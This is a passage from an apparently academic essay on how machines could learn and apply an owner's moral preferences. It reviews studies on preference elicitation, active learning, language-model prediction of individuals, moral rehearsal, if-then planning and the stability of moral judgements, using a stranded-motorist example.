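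The stored rule contains the designer's scores, not the owner's. The owner's reasons serve only as a check, so two people who take the fruit for somewhat different reasons get identical entries, and someone with unusual reasons may get no entry. Elsewhere in the paper, Donati and colleagues imagine a woman who helps the clerk and scores her reasons (5, 2, 2, 5), perhaps because she finds helping gratifying. Their sample designer's scores for helping are (5, 2, 4, 1), which gives a similarity of 10/16, or 0.625. A program with the same threshold would therefore discard the answer of a plainly helpful person, though a lower threshold would keep it. Donati and colleagues leave the threshold adjustable and allow the designer's scores to vary between users, but somebody still has to decide how far an owner's reasons may differ from the expected ones.

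The wording of the questions matters too. "Do I go in and grab one?" is about what the respondent would do, and Donati and colleagues say they want to describe people's conduct without judging it. But an owner may admit that she would take the fruit, even though she thinks she shouldn't and wants her robot to leave it on the tree. It would be better to ask her what the machine should do in her absence.

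### From one setting to another

Because the profile stores scores instead of particular actions, a machine can apply it to choices the owner has never considered. Donati and colleagues give the example of a digital assistant that holds its user's place in an electronic queue. Swapping places with a person in a wheelchair scores (4, 4, 4, 5), while keeping the place scores (4, 4, 2, 2). The assistant looks for a stored rule from a similar setting with similar options, then takes the action that corresponds to the owner's earlier choice.

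Donati and colleagues don't settle when a stored setting counts as similar to a new one. The assistant could use the stored setting that differs from the new one in the fewest yes-or-no features, or it could compare the options' scores. If nothing matches exactly, it could also do nothing or choose at random. They hope a program can eventually learn the transfer rule from examples. They collected no data, so the paper offers a format for profiles but no evidence about how often a transferred choice would match what the owner wanted.

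Transfer will probably be hard, judging by the paper's own similarity scores. On the measure used in the fruit example, helping the clerk has a similarity of 0.61 to swapping places and 0.60 to keeping the place, so an assistant that relied on the scores alone would learn almost nothing from the owner's helpfulness at the post office. Taking the fruit has a similarity of 0.53 to swapping and 0.62 to keeping, so the assistant would conclude from the fruit example that its owner would not give up her place to a wheelchair user. A sensible rule would also compare the settings and might exclude inferences from an orchard to a queue, but then the owner would have to answer questions about many more settings.

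Using more principles would distinguish actions better, but Donati and colleagues point out that it would also make generalising harder. Small changes to a scene can change a person's choice. Some people who would leave fruit on a tree might take it if more fruit lay rotting on the ground. The other options available can matter too. A person may pick the apple from an apple, a peach and a pear, but pick the peach when there is no pear, so the profile stores the full set of options with each choice. If the owner says the robot should let the neighbour in when the only alternative is to leave her outside, that answer may not hold when the robot can also ring the police.

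### Choosing between two cases

In another method, the owner chooses between two cases at a time, and the machine estimates from her choices how much weight she gives each feature. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) includes a comparison from a study of kidney allocation. Patient A works 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependents and has waited five years. Patient B works 30 hours a week, has no elderly dependents and has waited one year. Only one kidney is available, and either patient would gain 25 years of life from it.

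Statisticians often analyse such choices with the Bradley-Terry model. In the version for cases with several features, each patient gets a score, which is the sum of the patient's features multiplied by the respondent's weights. The logarithm of the odds that she chooses A over B is then the difference between the two scores:

ln(probability of A / probability of B) = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + …

Here each *d* is the difference between the patients on one feature, and each *w* is the weight of that feature.

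Suppose the respondent's weights are 0.05 for each weekly hour of work, 0.5 for each elderly dependent and 0.2 for each year of waiting. Patient A works 20 fewer hours a week than patient B, has three more elderly dependents and has waited four years longer. The log-odds of choosing A are −20 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.3, which gives a 79% chance that she chooses A. Someone who gives no weight to dependents but otherwise agrees with her has log-odds of −0.2 and chooses A 45% of the time.

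A learning program estimates the weights from the respondent's answers by finding the weights that make all the answers together most probable. If she chooses B, the program lowers its estimate of how much she cares about dependents. Her choice is no evidence of how she values years of life, since both patients would gain the same number.

The formula that described the noisy driver at the roadside is used here for answers instead of actions. For the empty car, the owner would choose between two courses of action that differ in features such as how long a stranger waits in the cold and how late the car reaches the music school. The resulting weights are easy to explain to the owner. In the kidney example, one elderly dependent counts as much as ten weekly hours of work, and a respondent who finds that absurd can say so.

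But adding up weighted features can misrepresent her views. A ten-minute delay matters little if her daughter is indoors with a teacher but a great deal if the girl is alone on the pavement, so the right weight for one feature depends on another. Keswani and colleagues cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who called the assumption that moral factors add up "The Additive Fallacy". The program can include a combined feature, such as being late while the child is alone, but each combination adds another weight to learn and so requires more answers from her.

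### Choosing the next question

People tire of answering questions, so a machine should avoid asking ones it can learn little from. If an owner has already favoured patients with dependents five times, a sixth easy comparison will add little. Active learning picks each new comparison based on the answers so far. Keswani and colleagues compared two such methods with asking questions at random. One picks the comparison whose answer is most uncertain under its current estimate of the respondent's preferences. The other, a Bayesian method, picks the comparison whose answer is expected to reveal the most about those preferences.

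The researchers tested the methods on simulated respondents whose true weights they knew. Each run had up to 50 questions about cases with 3 to 15 features, and they then checked the learned weights on 1,000 new comparisons. Both adaptive methods beat random questions as long as the respondents' weights stayed fixed and the program had the right kind of formula. When respondents often gave the wrong answer on close calls, only the Bayesian method kept its lead.

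Adaptive questions helped little or not at all when respondents' weights fluctuated between questions, or when respondents relied heavily on information the program lacked. When respondents' values changed completely halfway through, the Bayesian method with five features overtook random questions again within about 20 questions. With ten features, both adaptive methods did no better than random questions after the change, and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen their questions to suit values the respondent no longer held.

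It matters a good deal whether an owner has settled views when the questions begin. Keswani and colleagues report that people's first few choices in an unfamiliar area are often unstable, and suggest that a program could ignore them or give them less weight. A car could start with varied practice cases, then choose each new question based on the owner's earlier answers. This is still a conjecture, because the simulations included no human respondents. Real owners might also dislike a program that starts with the hardest cases, where they are least sure of their answers.

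### Asking when a dilemma comes up

An owner can't foresee every situation in which her values will conflict. *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, by Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin, describes a system that waits until a dilemma arises, prompts the user for a decision and reuses the answer. They built it for a simulated smart grid, in which a program for each building chooses how much energy to take from the building's battery, the local grid and the national grid. Each program pursues well-being, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability.

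First, the program tries out many actions and learns how well each one serves each value. It keeps the four results separate because a single total would hide conflicts between values. An action that half satisfies two values has the same total as one that fully satisfies the first and ignores the second, but a user may care very much which one the program chooses.

The user then sets a threshold for each value as a percentage of the best achievable result. She might accept any action that reaches 60% on both ecology and well-being, or 80% on ecology and 50% on well-being. If at least one action meets her thresholds, the program acts without her input. If none does, it treats the situation as a dilemma, removes near-duplicates and any action that another matches or beats on every value, and shows her the remaining options.

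The owner picks an action and shows when her answer applies by setting a lower and upper limit for each of the 11 numbers that describe the situation, such as the time of day. When a later dilemma falls within all these limits, the program repeats her choice.

Automatic grouping of dilemmas failed, so the user is asked to draw the limits, though this may seem laborious. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, a chapter of Chaput's doctoral thesis, describes two attempts. One grouped dilemmas that the program already represented in the same way internally. It produced 1,826 groups in 10,000 steps, and more than half of the groups occurred only once. The other used a clustering algorithm, which kept creating new groups because the dilemmas seemed too far apart. Distance was also a poor guide to moral similarity, since the difference between 2:00 and 2:01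 probably changes nothing, while a drop in comfort from 50% to 49% could matter to the user.

With user-drawn contexts, the program asked 42 questions in 10,000 steps, most of them in the first 50 steps. Filtering reduced the options from 45 to about four per dilemma. This is promising for owners who want few interruptions, but Chaput was the only user, and he knew exactly how the system worked. He had also set his thresholds so high that no action ever met them, so every step counted as a dilemma. The experiment therefore showed that the program could reuse answers, but not that it could distinguish dilemmas from routine decisions. The number of questions also doesn't show how often Chaput would have agreed with the choices the program made without asking him.

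Users are also limited to the actions that the program has discovered. In a separate test, Chaput and colleagues gave the program 20 random sets of priorities. Its average score for environmental sustainability stayed around 0.2 out of 1 whatever the priorities were, so even a user who put the environment first would have had few good options. The thesis adds that showing users what the program can achieve would help them set realistic thresholds, but might encourage them to expect too little.

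The method has a weakness when the owner is absent, because it needs her when a new kind of dilemma appears. A car could avoid this by running through simulated journeys with her before she leaves for the airport. Chaput in effect did this by answering questions about a simulated building. Roadside encounters would be harder to divide into contexts, though, because how frightened a neighbour looks can't be set on a slider with natural limits, as the hour and the temperature can.

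### Predicting one person's answers

Language models could make hand-made features and sliders unnecessary, because they can read a dilemma described in ordinary words. Deng, Wang and colleagues tested this approach in *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper. They recruited 200 people online, and each answered yes or no to 300 everyday moral dilemmas. The researchers trained a small language model, BERT, on the answers of 120 participants. They then made a copy for each person and trained it further on that person's answers.

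The personal copies correctly predicted their owners' answers 63.4% of the time on dilemmas left out of training, compared with 60.2% for the group model and 50% for guessing. Personal training on about 200 answers from each participant therefore improved accuracy by only about three percentage points. The gain came from the dilemmas that divided people most, while the personal copies did slightly worse than the group model where most people agreed.

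Choices about which patient should get a kidney are much easier to predict. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) used data from 132 people who had each made 40 choices between two patients. They gave several language models 20 of a person's choices as examples and asked them to predict the other 20. They also trained two simple programs on the same 20 choices, separately for each person.

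| Method | Correct without the person's choices | Correct with 20 of them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6% |
| Small neural network | – | 82.4% |

Twenty answers evidently contain a lot of information about a person's choices, but the language models failed to use it. Some did worse with the examples than without them. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The small network also had an easier task than BERT, because it received each patient as a short list of numbers. Its score doesn't show how much it learned about the individual. Most people prefer to give a kidney to a younger patient or a lighter drinker, so a network could score well by learning these common preferences. Dickerson and colleagues did not compare it with a network trained on all the participants'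 answers together.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) used examples of individual evaluators' judgements to predict, among other things, which responses they would judge more harmless. Its predictions were much more accurate than chance, but not significantly better than always guessing the answer that the evaluator gave most often. This second comparison matters because a program can often be right without learning to tell cases apart. If an owner wants her car to drive on in 70% of imagined cases, a program that always predicts "drive on" is right 70% of the time, but it has learned nothing about when she would want the car to stop, and those are the cases that matter to the motorist.

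*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found something similar for personality questionnaires, though these don't test moral views. Language models often kept their average error low by staying close to typical answers. Only a few combinations of model and trait showed clear signs of predicting the individual, and GPT-4 gave the most convincing results. An owner with ordinary views would hardly notice the difference between such a model and one that really predicted her, but an owner with unusual ethics would get a machine that applies typical ethics instead of her own.

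### Who picks the questions

Deng and colleagues also paired participants, selected dilemmas on which the two people's personal copies predicted opposite answers, and put those dilemmas to the participants themselves. The pairs disagreed on 43% of the dilemmas, compared with 37% when a model without the training made the selection. When a pair disagreed, both people answered as their own copies had predicted 77% of the time, compared with 48% for the model without the training.

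The 77% overstates the copies' accuracy because it leaves out the dilemmas on which the pair agreed. On each of those, one of the two opposite predictions must have been wrong. If we include them, about 62% of the predictions were right, close to the result of the main test.

Deng and colleagues conclude that such agents can manipulate people's moral choices, but the experiment changed only which dilemmas people saw. Nobody answered the same dilemma with and without the selection, so the experiment gives no evidence that anyone changed their mind.

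The selection of dilemmas could still matter for ethical profiles, because it can make owners look more alike or more divided than a random set would. A manufacturer that wanted to test one version of its software instead of a thousand could ask mostly about cases on which nearly everyone agrees, then report that its customers share the same ethics.

### Profiles the owner can check

An owner could protect herself against a poor selection, or a poor guess, by reading her profile. This is easy if the profile is a short list of weights or a table of contexts with an action for each. It is much harder if the profile is a trained copy of a language model, because the information is spread across millions of numbers. Deng and colleagues tried to interpret theirs by relating the dilemmas to named concepts. They found two main groups of participants, one that attended most to loyalty and another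 that focused on who was responsible. This is interesting as psychology, but it would not help an owner predict what her car will do about a stranded motorist.

Combining a language model with a small personal model might work better. The language model could turn the scene into a few plain facts, for instance that the motorist seems unhurt, the car is empty and the child is waiting indoors. The personal model could then apply the owner's weights to them. The kidney results give some support for using a small model for the weighing, since the simple programs learned more from 20 answers than the language models did. The designer would still choose which facts the language model looks for, so an owner would have no way to express a concern that is not on the list.

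Checking matters most to people who expect to be absent for good, because they have to exercise their control in advance and will not be able to correct the machine later. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 participants in four workshops trained a prototype agent to speak for them about medical care if they lost the capacity to decide. The researchers studied how participants coped with the task and which features they asked for, and arranged these by how much autonomy the agent would have and how much control the person would keep.

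A car or a robot could keep the check short by setting aside ten of the owner's answers while it builds her profile, then predicting them and showing her which it got wrong. It should also report how many it would have got right by always guessing her most common answer, because a profile that can't beat that guess captures very little about her.

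## Rehearsing imagined cases to settle one's own commitments

Asking an owner about imagined cases works best when she already has a view to report. If she has never considered whether an empty car should stop for a stranded motorist, she may make up an answer on the spot. But she can also use the imagined case to find out what she thinks. She keeps picturing the dark road, the man beside his car and what would follow from each choice until she knows what she wants. If this rehearsal goes well, it leaves her with a commitment.

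A machine should treat its owner's quick answer as one more piece of evidence about her, alongside her driving record, but treat her commitment as closer to an instruction.

### Deliberation as dramatic rehearsal

The philosopher John Dewey (1922), in *Human Nature and Conduct*, called deliberation "a dramatic rehearsal (in imagination) of various competing possible lines of action". It begins when habit and impulse conflict and a person stops acting. She imagines following each tendency and notices whether the outcome attracts or repels her. She can take back an act she has only imagined, so a mistake does no harm. She chooses once some combination of her competing tendencies meets no further obstacle.

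Suppose a driver sees the stranded motorist and wants to help, but is used to driving straight home. When she imagines stopping, she dislikes the thought of a stranger leaning in at her window, but she also dislikes the thought of driving on and him still standing there while she eats dinner. Then she thinks of stopping a little way ahead, keeping the doors locked and ringing for help. She could not have chosen this option on a questionnaire that offered only "stop" and "drive on".

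On Dewey's account, the driver had too many preferences beforehand, and choosing combined them into one. A program that estimates her weights from quick comparisons may therefore be measuring a conflict she hasn't resolved. Dewey also denied that people deliberate by adding up profits and losses. He probably overstated this, since some people do decide by listing pros and cons, but his view is a fair reason not to assume that an owner's weights exist before she has thought about the case.

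Dewey thought that even a vivid rehearsal can lead to an unreasonable choice, because sometimes one object crowds everything else out of a person's imagination. For him, a reasonable choice takes account of all the competing tendencies.

### A decision about a pregnancy

Rommetveit, Scully and Porz (2013), in *The Role of Moral Imagination in Patients' Decision-Making*, applied Dewey's idea to a real decision. In 2004, two of them had interviewed a woman in Basel whom they call Katrin. She had young twins and was pregnant again when a scan showed an enlarged neck fold, a possible sign of a chromosomal disorder. Katrin had already thought about having a disabled child, and had told her husband that Down syndrome would not be reason enough for an abortion. But the diagnosis was trisomy 13, which the paper describes as invariably lethal. Her doctors offered an abortion, and she kept asking herself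 whether she had to kill a living being. Then one of the twins became dangerously ill. Exhausted, she suddenly saw herself as a mother bear who had to care for the offspring she already had, and she decided to have the abortion.

Rommetveit and colleagues argue that the image helped Katrin rearrange her ideas about what a mother owes to whom, so that she could act and still see herself as a good mother. Their evidence is a single interview about time, which they reinterpreted after they later became interested in imagination. They acknowledge that the case may favour their reading, and that Katrin may have thought of the bear only when she told the story. They also describe her decision as more like a reflex than free reflection, which makes it a poor model for an owner thinking calmly at home.

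The case is more useful as a warning. Katrin formed her earlier view with a different diagnosis in mind, when neither twin was in hospital. A machine that had stored that view as a general commitment would have applied it to a situation she had never imagined.

### Feeling the outcome in advance

Rehearsal could strengthen a commitment in three ways. The owner may imagine how it would feel to have acted, make an if-then plan that ties her choice to a specific cue, or bring her judgements about many cases into line with a principle.

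Katrin's story illustrates the part that feeling can play, but experiments on temptation come closer to showing that imagining an outcome changes what people do. According to Scientific American's *Why Honest People Do Dishonest Things*, researchers prompted some participants to think about past temptations and then watched how they behaved in an exercise. In the first experiment, 196 business students played buyers and sellers of historic homes. Sheldon, one of the researchers, says this forewarning helped people prepare to resist temptation.

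These experiments concern moral conduct, but people who resist the temptation to cheat usually already know that cheating is wrong. The owner of the empty car is trying to work out what would be right, and forewarning may do little to help her with that.

### If-then plans

Psychologists call an if-then plan that links an action to a particular situation an implementation intention. Someone whose goal is "I want to eat more fruit" might plan, "If I want a snack, then I will eat an apple first." *If-then planning* (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, 2021) explains that such a plan makes the situation easier to notice and the response more automatic.

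If-then plans are useful because people often fail to act on good intentions. In pooled experiments, strengthening people's intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed their behaviour by only 0.33. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants that found an average effect of *d* = 0.65. *d* is the difference between the average results with and without a plan, divided by the standard deviation. If results follow a bell curve, this means the average planner did better than about 74% of people without a plan. A newer meta-analysis of 642 tests found effects between 0.27 and 0.66 for thoughts, feelings and behaviour. The effects were larger when people were highly motivated, used the if-then format and rehearsed their plans.

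Much of this research is about topics like diet and exercise, but one study that Bieleke and colleagues describe is closer to the ethics of driving. In that study, 139 British drivers in a simulator faced situations that tempt people to speed, such as getting stuck behind a slow vehicle. Drivers who had planned for the same situation or a similar one sped less than those who had only read educational messages. Plans for dissimilar situations, such as a traffic light turning red, had no effect.

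Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer (2020), in *Strategic Self-Regulation in Groups*, tested cooperation with real money at stake. They had 134 students each run an imaginary airline in an alliance and choose between a price that was best for both airlines and one that was better for themselves. Students who had planned to get the alliance the highest payoff cooperated with fellow members in 4.80 of 8 choices, compared with 2.33 for students with a neutral plan. Merely adopting the group's revenue as a goal made no significant difference. The plan didn't significantly increase cooperation with outsiders, or in a similar investment game that the students hadn't planned for, partly because it mentioned only the alliance. Still, an owner who commits herself to helping neighbours shouldn't expect that commitment to cover strangers.

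If-then plans can also serve aims unrelated to ethics. Kirk et al. (2011), in *Self-Regulation in Ultimatum Bargaining*, found that plans for controlling impulsive responses made people more likely to accept unfair offers when accepting paid more than refusing. People may refuse such offers on impulse, but also to take a stand against unfairness.

If-then plans also cause mistakes. In an experiment by Bieleke and colleagues, students classified shapes on a screen. Some had only the goal of responding quickly to one particular shape, while others had an if-then plan for doing so. The table shows the share of correct answers for the other shapes.

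| Other shape | Correct response | With a goal only | With an if-then plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked similar | Same as planned | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| Looked similar | Different | 94.3% | 90.5% |
| Looked different | Same as planned | 90.5% | 83.7% |
| Looked different | Different | 93.2% | 92.3% |

Students with a plan made more mistakes when a shape similar to the one in their plan needed a different response, and when an unfamiliar shape needed the planned response. A car with a rule to stop for people waving at the roadside could make both mistakes. It might stop for a man who is waving to warn drivers about ice, and pass a woman slumped over her steering wheel because she isn't waving.

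The large effects of if-then plans provide little evidence about whether a machine will represent its owner well. They measure how much a plan helps people do what they already intend, and a car has no forgetfulness or fear to overcome. The format does make the car's instructions more precise, because the owner has to say when her commitment applies.

### Bringing judgements and principles into line

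Reflective equilibrium, a term from John Rawls, is the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. A person starts with judgements she is fairly confident about and looks for a principle that explains them. When the principle conflicts with her judgement about another case, she revises whichever she finds less convincing.

Dewey defended a similar view in *Human Nature and Conduct*. He treated moral principles as hypotheses that sum up past experience, and thought people should revise them when they work badly in new cases. He also warned against the excuse "Just this once", which lets someone treat each lapse as separate from the rest.

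Some evidence suggests that considering cases together helps. PsyPost's *Anticipating temptation may reduce unethical behavior, research finds* describes an online experiment with 161 people and six workplace scenarios, such as stealing office supplies or calling in sick when merely tired. Participants were less inclined to support the unethical acts if they had both written about temptation beforehand and considered all six scenarios at once. The experiment measured what people said they supported, not what they did, and it didn't ask them to form a principle.

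*All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at how people adjust their views. It reports interviews with 46 experts on driverless cars, most of whom had worked on developing them. The interviewers gave them two dilemmas. In one, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car, which must either crash and kill its occupant or swerve and kill a pedestrian on the pavement. After each answer, the interviewers changed the case to challenge it, for instance by adding people, changing their ages or putting a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road.

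Eight experts changed their minds about both dilemmas and another eight about one of them. Thirteen kept their views on both. Eleven wavered without committing to a new position, and six avoided answering, some because they rejected the choice between two options.

Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives at stake, some to explain why they had changed their minds and others why they hadn't. One reasoned that anybody would save a thousand people over one, and saw no strong reason to treat two against one differently. Another agreed that a bus full of people could at some point justify killing one person, but set the bar "pretty high". The two judged the extreme case similarly but drew different principles from it. Ten experts appealed to the rules of the road. Eight kept their view of the boulder case because the occupant had accepted the risk of travelling and the pedestrian had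 not.

The interviews show that changing a case can bring out reasons that a single answer would miss. Nobody questioned the experts again later, so we don't know whether it also makes their views firmer. The interviewers also tailored their challenges to each person, so we can't use the counts to judge which changes mattered most. The eleven who wavered may be the most instructive group for an ethical profile, because a program that forced them to say yes or no would have recorded a commitment they didn't have.

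### Rehearsing the stranded motorist

An owner could combine feeling, planning and comparing cases in one session. Her car begins with a specific scene. It is seven o'clock on a winter evening, just above freezing. The car is empty, her daughter is indoors with the music teacher, and a man beside a broken-down vehicle is waving. The car asks what else she would want to know, as Milford and colleagues did with their two pedestrians, so that she can raise concerns its designers didn't think of. She then decides that the car should stop nearby, speak to the man and call for help.

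Next, she imagines what might happen after stopping and after driving on, including results she would dislike. The man might smash a window, or he might fall ill after the car has gone. She also imagines being the man. Dewey recommended asking how we would be willing to be treated in a similar case, to guard against thinking of ourselves as an exception.

The car then changes one feature at a time.

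| Change to the scene | What she wants the car to do | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stop, speak to him and call for help | Nobody should stand in the cold to save me time |
| Her daughter is waiting alone outside | Call for help without stopping | My daughter comes first |
| It is a warm afternoon on a busy road | Drive on | He can easily get help |
| There are two men | Drive on, then changes her mind | Two men are more dangerous |
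| The man asks for a lift | Undecided | – |

Her answer about the two men conflicts with her principle. They may be more dangerous to a driver, but nobody is in the car. She could keep her answer by admitting that she also cares about the car itself. Instead, she decides that stopping is worth the risk of a broken window, and tells the car to stop for two men as well.

With ten yes-or-no features, changing one at a time takes 11 cases, while covering every combination would take 1,024. Changing one at a time misses cases in which two changes favor opposite choices, such as a daughter waiting alone on a night cold enough to endanger the motorist. The owner should rehearse a few of these as well.

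Finally, she writes down her commitment:

> If my car is empty and someone beside a broken-down vehicle waves at it on a cold night, it should stop nearby, speak to them with the doors locked and call for help. Nobody should stand in the cold to save me time. If my daughter is waiting alone outside, it should call for help without stopping.

The car stores this commitment as endorsed, with the date and the cases she considered, and stores the lift as undecided. If it infers what she would want for a cyclist with a puncture, it marks the result as a guess. If she later drives past a motorist herself, it asks her about the conflict and keeps the commitment in place until she answers.

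Her reason helps with cases that the rule describes badly, such as the man warning about ice, who doesn't need rescuing from the cold, and the woman slumped at the wheel, who may. One of Milford and colleagues' experts objected to giving a car exceptions at all, because "you'll soon run out of lists". That is a good argument against relying on exceptions alone, but a stated reason can cover cases that nobody listed if the car can interpret it.

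None of these researchers tested rehearsal as a way to instruct a machine. The procedure is extrapolated from work on deliberation, planning and moral judgement. A direct test would randomly assign some owners to rehearse cases and others only to answer questions about them. Some months later, researchers would show both groups what their machines would do in new cases and compare how often the owners approved.

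### Imagining oneself at one's best

It is easy to be generous when a case is only imagined. Dewey wrote that "we see what we want to see", and he thought people dwell on favourable consequences until they hardly notice the unfavourable ones. An owner may picture a grateful motorist and a daughter who doesn't mind waiting. She may also want her profile to make her look good.

This is less of a problem for an empty car than for a driver, who may be too frightened to stop. If the owner describes herself as more helpful than she has ever been, the car can make the description true by acting on it, though she will still have to pay for the window.

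Losing money can lead people to abandon a plan. In experiments by Legrand and colleagues, which Bieleke and colleagues summarise, students planned to pick a particular kind of card as quickly as possible and then found that picking the earliest one lost them money. The share of these cards they chose fell from 72% in the first quarter of the task to 31% in the last. An owner who makes a commitment without imagining what it will cost may likewise abandon it after the first repair bill, so the imagined cases should include the costs.

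### Whoever chooses the cases

Milford and colleagues' interviewers challenged whatever answer they heard, but a manufacturer's software might challenge only one kind. If it described ambushes to every owner who wanted to stop for a stranded motorist, and never described the motorist freezing to death to those who wanted to drive on, many owners might end up with the policy that suited the manufacturer's insurers, while believing they had reached it themselves. That makes biased rehearsal more troubling than a biased default, because nobody mistakes a default for their own considered view.

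The way a case looks can matter as much as its content. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, compared black-and-white schematic drawings with animations of the same traffic scenes. In one example, an empty car's brakes fail as two pedestrians cross the road. In another, an empty car must choose its position on a narrow street with a wheelchair user on one pavement and another pedestrian on the other. One group of 103 people, mostly students, saw the drawings, and 101 others saw the animations. Both groups also read a short description and rated how relevant various considerations were to the car's decision, from 1 to 5.

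In scenes with little risk of injury, people who saw the drawings gave preserving the car an average of 3.8, while those who saw the animations gave it 3.1. Physical harm averaged 3.6 with the drawings and 3.8 with the animations. In dangerous scenes, the pedestrian's own responsibility for the risk averaged 3.1 with the drawings and 3.6 with the animations.

Gros and colleagues conclude that animations made people more utilitarian. That is a generous reading, because the animations also raised ratings for a pedestrian's social status and moral responsibility, which needn't reflect a concern for the greatest overall good. It is also unclear what caused the differences, since the researchers recruited the two groups about a year apart and the formats differed in colour, movement, depth and background detail. The study asked what a car should do on society's behalf, rather than asking participants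 to settle a personal commitment.

Viewers correctly judged the low-risk scenes non-critical only 50% of the time with the animations, against 60% with the drawings. An owner who rehearses a case by watching an animation may therefore overestimate the danger to a motorist. But a drawing may make the motorist too easy to ignore. The owner could rehearse the case in words first and then watch the animation, and the car could treat her view as undecided if her two answers differ.

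The maker should also publish its cases, include challenges to both answers, and let owners add their own cases. This wouldn't remove the maker's influence, but outsiders could check whether the cases favor one side.

### Commitments that get in the way of learning

A fixed commitment may also keep the person who made it from noticing a better option. Bieleke and colleagues describe an experiment in which 102 students had to find the actor Bill Murray's year of birth while visiting several websites. Students who had planned to look it up on a particular film site did well if they came across that site, but if they came across only Wikipedia, they did worse than students who had no such plan. The owner's car might similarly stop and call a breakdown service, missing a police patrol round the next bend.

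Dewey thought deliberation becomes irrational when an end is so fixed that a person foresees only what helps to achieve it. His remedy was to treat principles as hypotheses and watch how they work in practice. This is difficult for an absent owner, who learns what happened after her car stopped for a motorist only if the car reports it. If she had stopped herself, she would have found out whether he was grateful, drunk or dangerous, and might think differently next time.

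The car should report to its owner what happened, including what went badly. If it waited forty minutes with a man whose brother was already on the way, she may want to add a time limit. But she shouldn't have to revise the commitment after every disappointment, because it is partly meant to last through her bad moods. The car could wait a day and ask her to confirm any change before applying it, unless she wants it to become more cautious at once.

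## Whether a person's moral preferences stay the same

Designers who make a car wait a day before applying its owner's change of mind assume that some of her changes won't last. Anyone who builds a profile of her ethics also assumes that she has a settled preference for the car to learn. But if she would answer the same question differently on Thursday, a profile made on Tuesday may describe only what she preferred that day. Her answer could also depend on whether the choice is real or hypothetical, and on whether she makes it herself or programs a machine to make it.

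### The same question on different days

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people some of the same questions up to ten times in two weeks. In each session, participants compared 60 pairs of kidney patients and chose who should get the only kidney. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The main study analysed 52 people who had answered at least 300 questions, and a simpler study analysed 19.

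On the three pairs in the main study that nearly everyone agreed about, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. Three other pairs divided people, and on these they departed from their own usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. In one of these pairs, patient A would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependents and would be able to work 10 hours a week. Patient B would gain 20 years, had one dependent, would be able to work 30 hours and had waited two years longer. Patient A got 63% of the choices. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

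Participants seem to have answered inconsistently because the choices were close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights with the Bradley-Terry model and found that people wavered most when the two patients' scores were nearly equal. Someone who finds two patients about equally deserving can choose either one on different days without having changed her mind about anything. Carelessness seems a less likely explanation. On the pairs that divided people, participants spent longer on their unusual answers than on their usual ones (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair). The program also asked them to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

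In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. They analysed responses from 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. Each patient had eight features, and six pairs appeared twice in every session.

The researchers define response stability as the share of times a person gives her more frequent answer to a repeated pair. If she chooses patient A eight times out of ten, her response stability is 80%. On average, people gave their less frequent answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

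Departing from one's more frequent answer 20% of the time is more inconsistent than it sounds. The measure treats whichever answer turns out to be more common as the usual one, so even someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from it only about 34% of the time over six showings and 38% over ten. A person who chooses A 80% of the time will also give conflicting answers on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the occasions when she is asked twice.

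Keswani and colleagues also measured model stability, which concerns the way a person weighs the patients' features. They trained a simple program on her 60 answers from each session, then compared the programs' predictions for 10,000 new pairs. The measure corrects for agreement by chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the programs from two sessions agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. Stability was lower for sessions further apart, but its correlation with the time between them was weak (−0.12).

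Programs trained on only 60 answers will differ somewhat even if the person hasn't changed. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much by inventing a decision-maker who always applied the same rules in the same order. Programs trained on this decision-maker's separate sessions agreed on 88.6% of pairs, compared with 79.6% for a real person's sessions and 73.4% for two different people. So roughly half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions would appear even if she never changed. Still, programs trained on the same person's sessions agreed only about six percentage points more often than programs trained on two different people.

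### Unstable people are harder to predict

Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on both measures; 147 people were stable on both and 153 were unstable on both. For each person, they trained a small neural network on 80% of the person's answers and tested it on the rest. The share of wrong predictions was 16 percentage points higher in the unstable group. The gap was only 5 points with a language model trained on everyone's answers together, but this model made more mistakes than the personal networks in every group.

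Some of these mistakes are unavoidable. If an owner answers "stop" to the same question 80% of the time, even a program that predicts her answers as well as possible will be wrong about one in five. A high error rate doesn't mean that the program has learned the wrong values. Another result from the study is better evidence that people changed. In the unstable group, networks trained on a single session usually became less accurate as participants answered more questions afterwards. If people's answers had only varied randomly around a fixed view, a network would have been as accurate in the last session as in the one right after its training session.

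The participants were laypeople who were not allocating real kidneys. The sessions spanned only days, but a car may have to rely on answers that are several years old.

### Imagining a choice and making it

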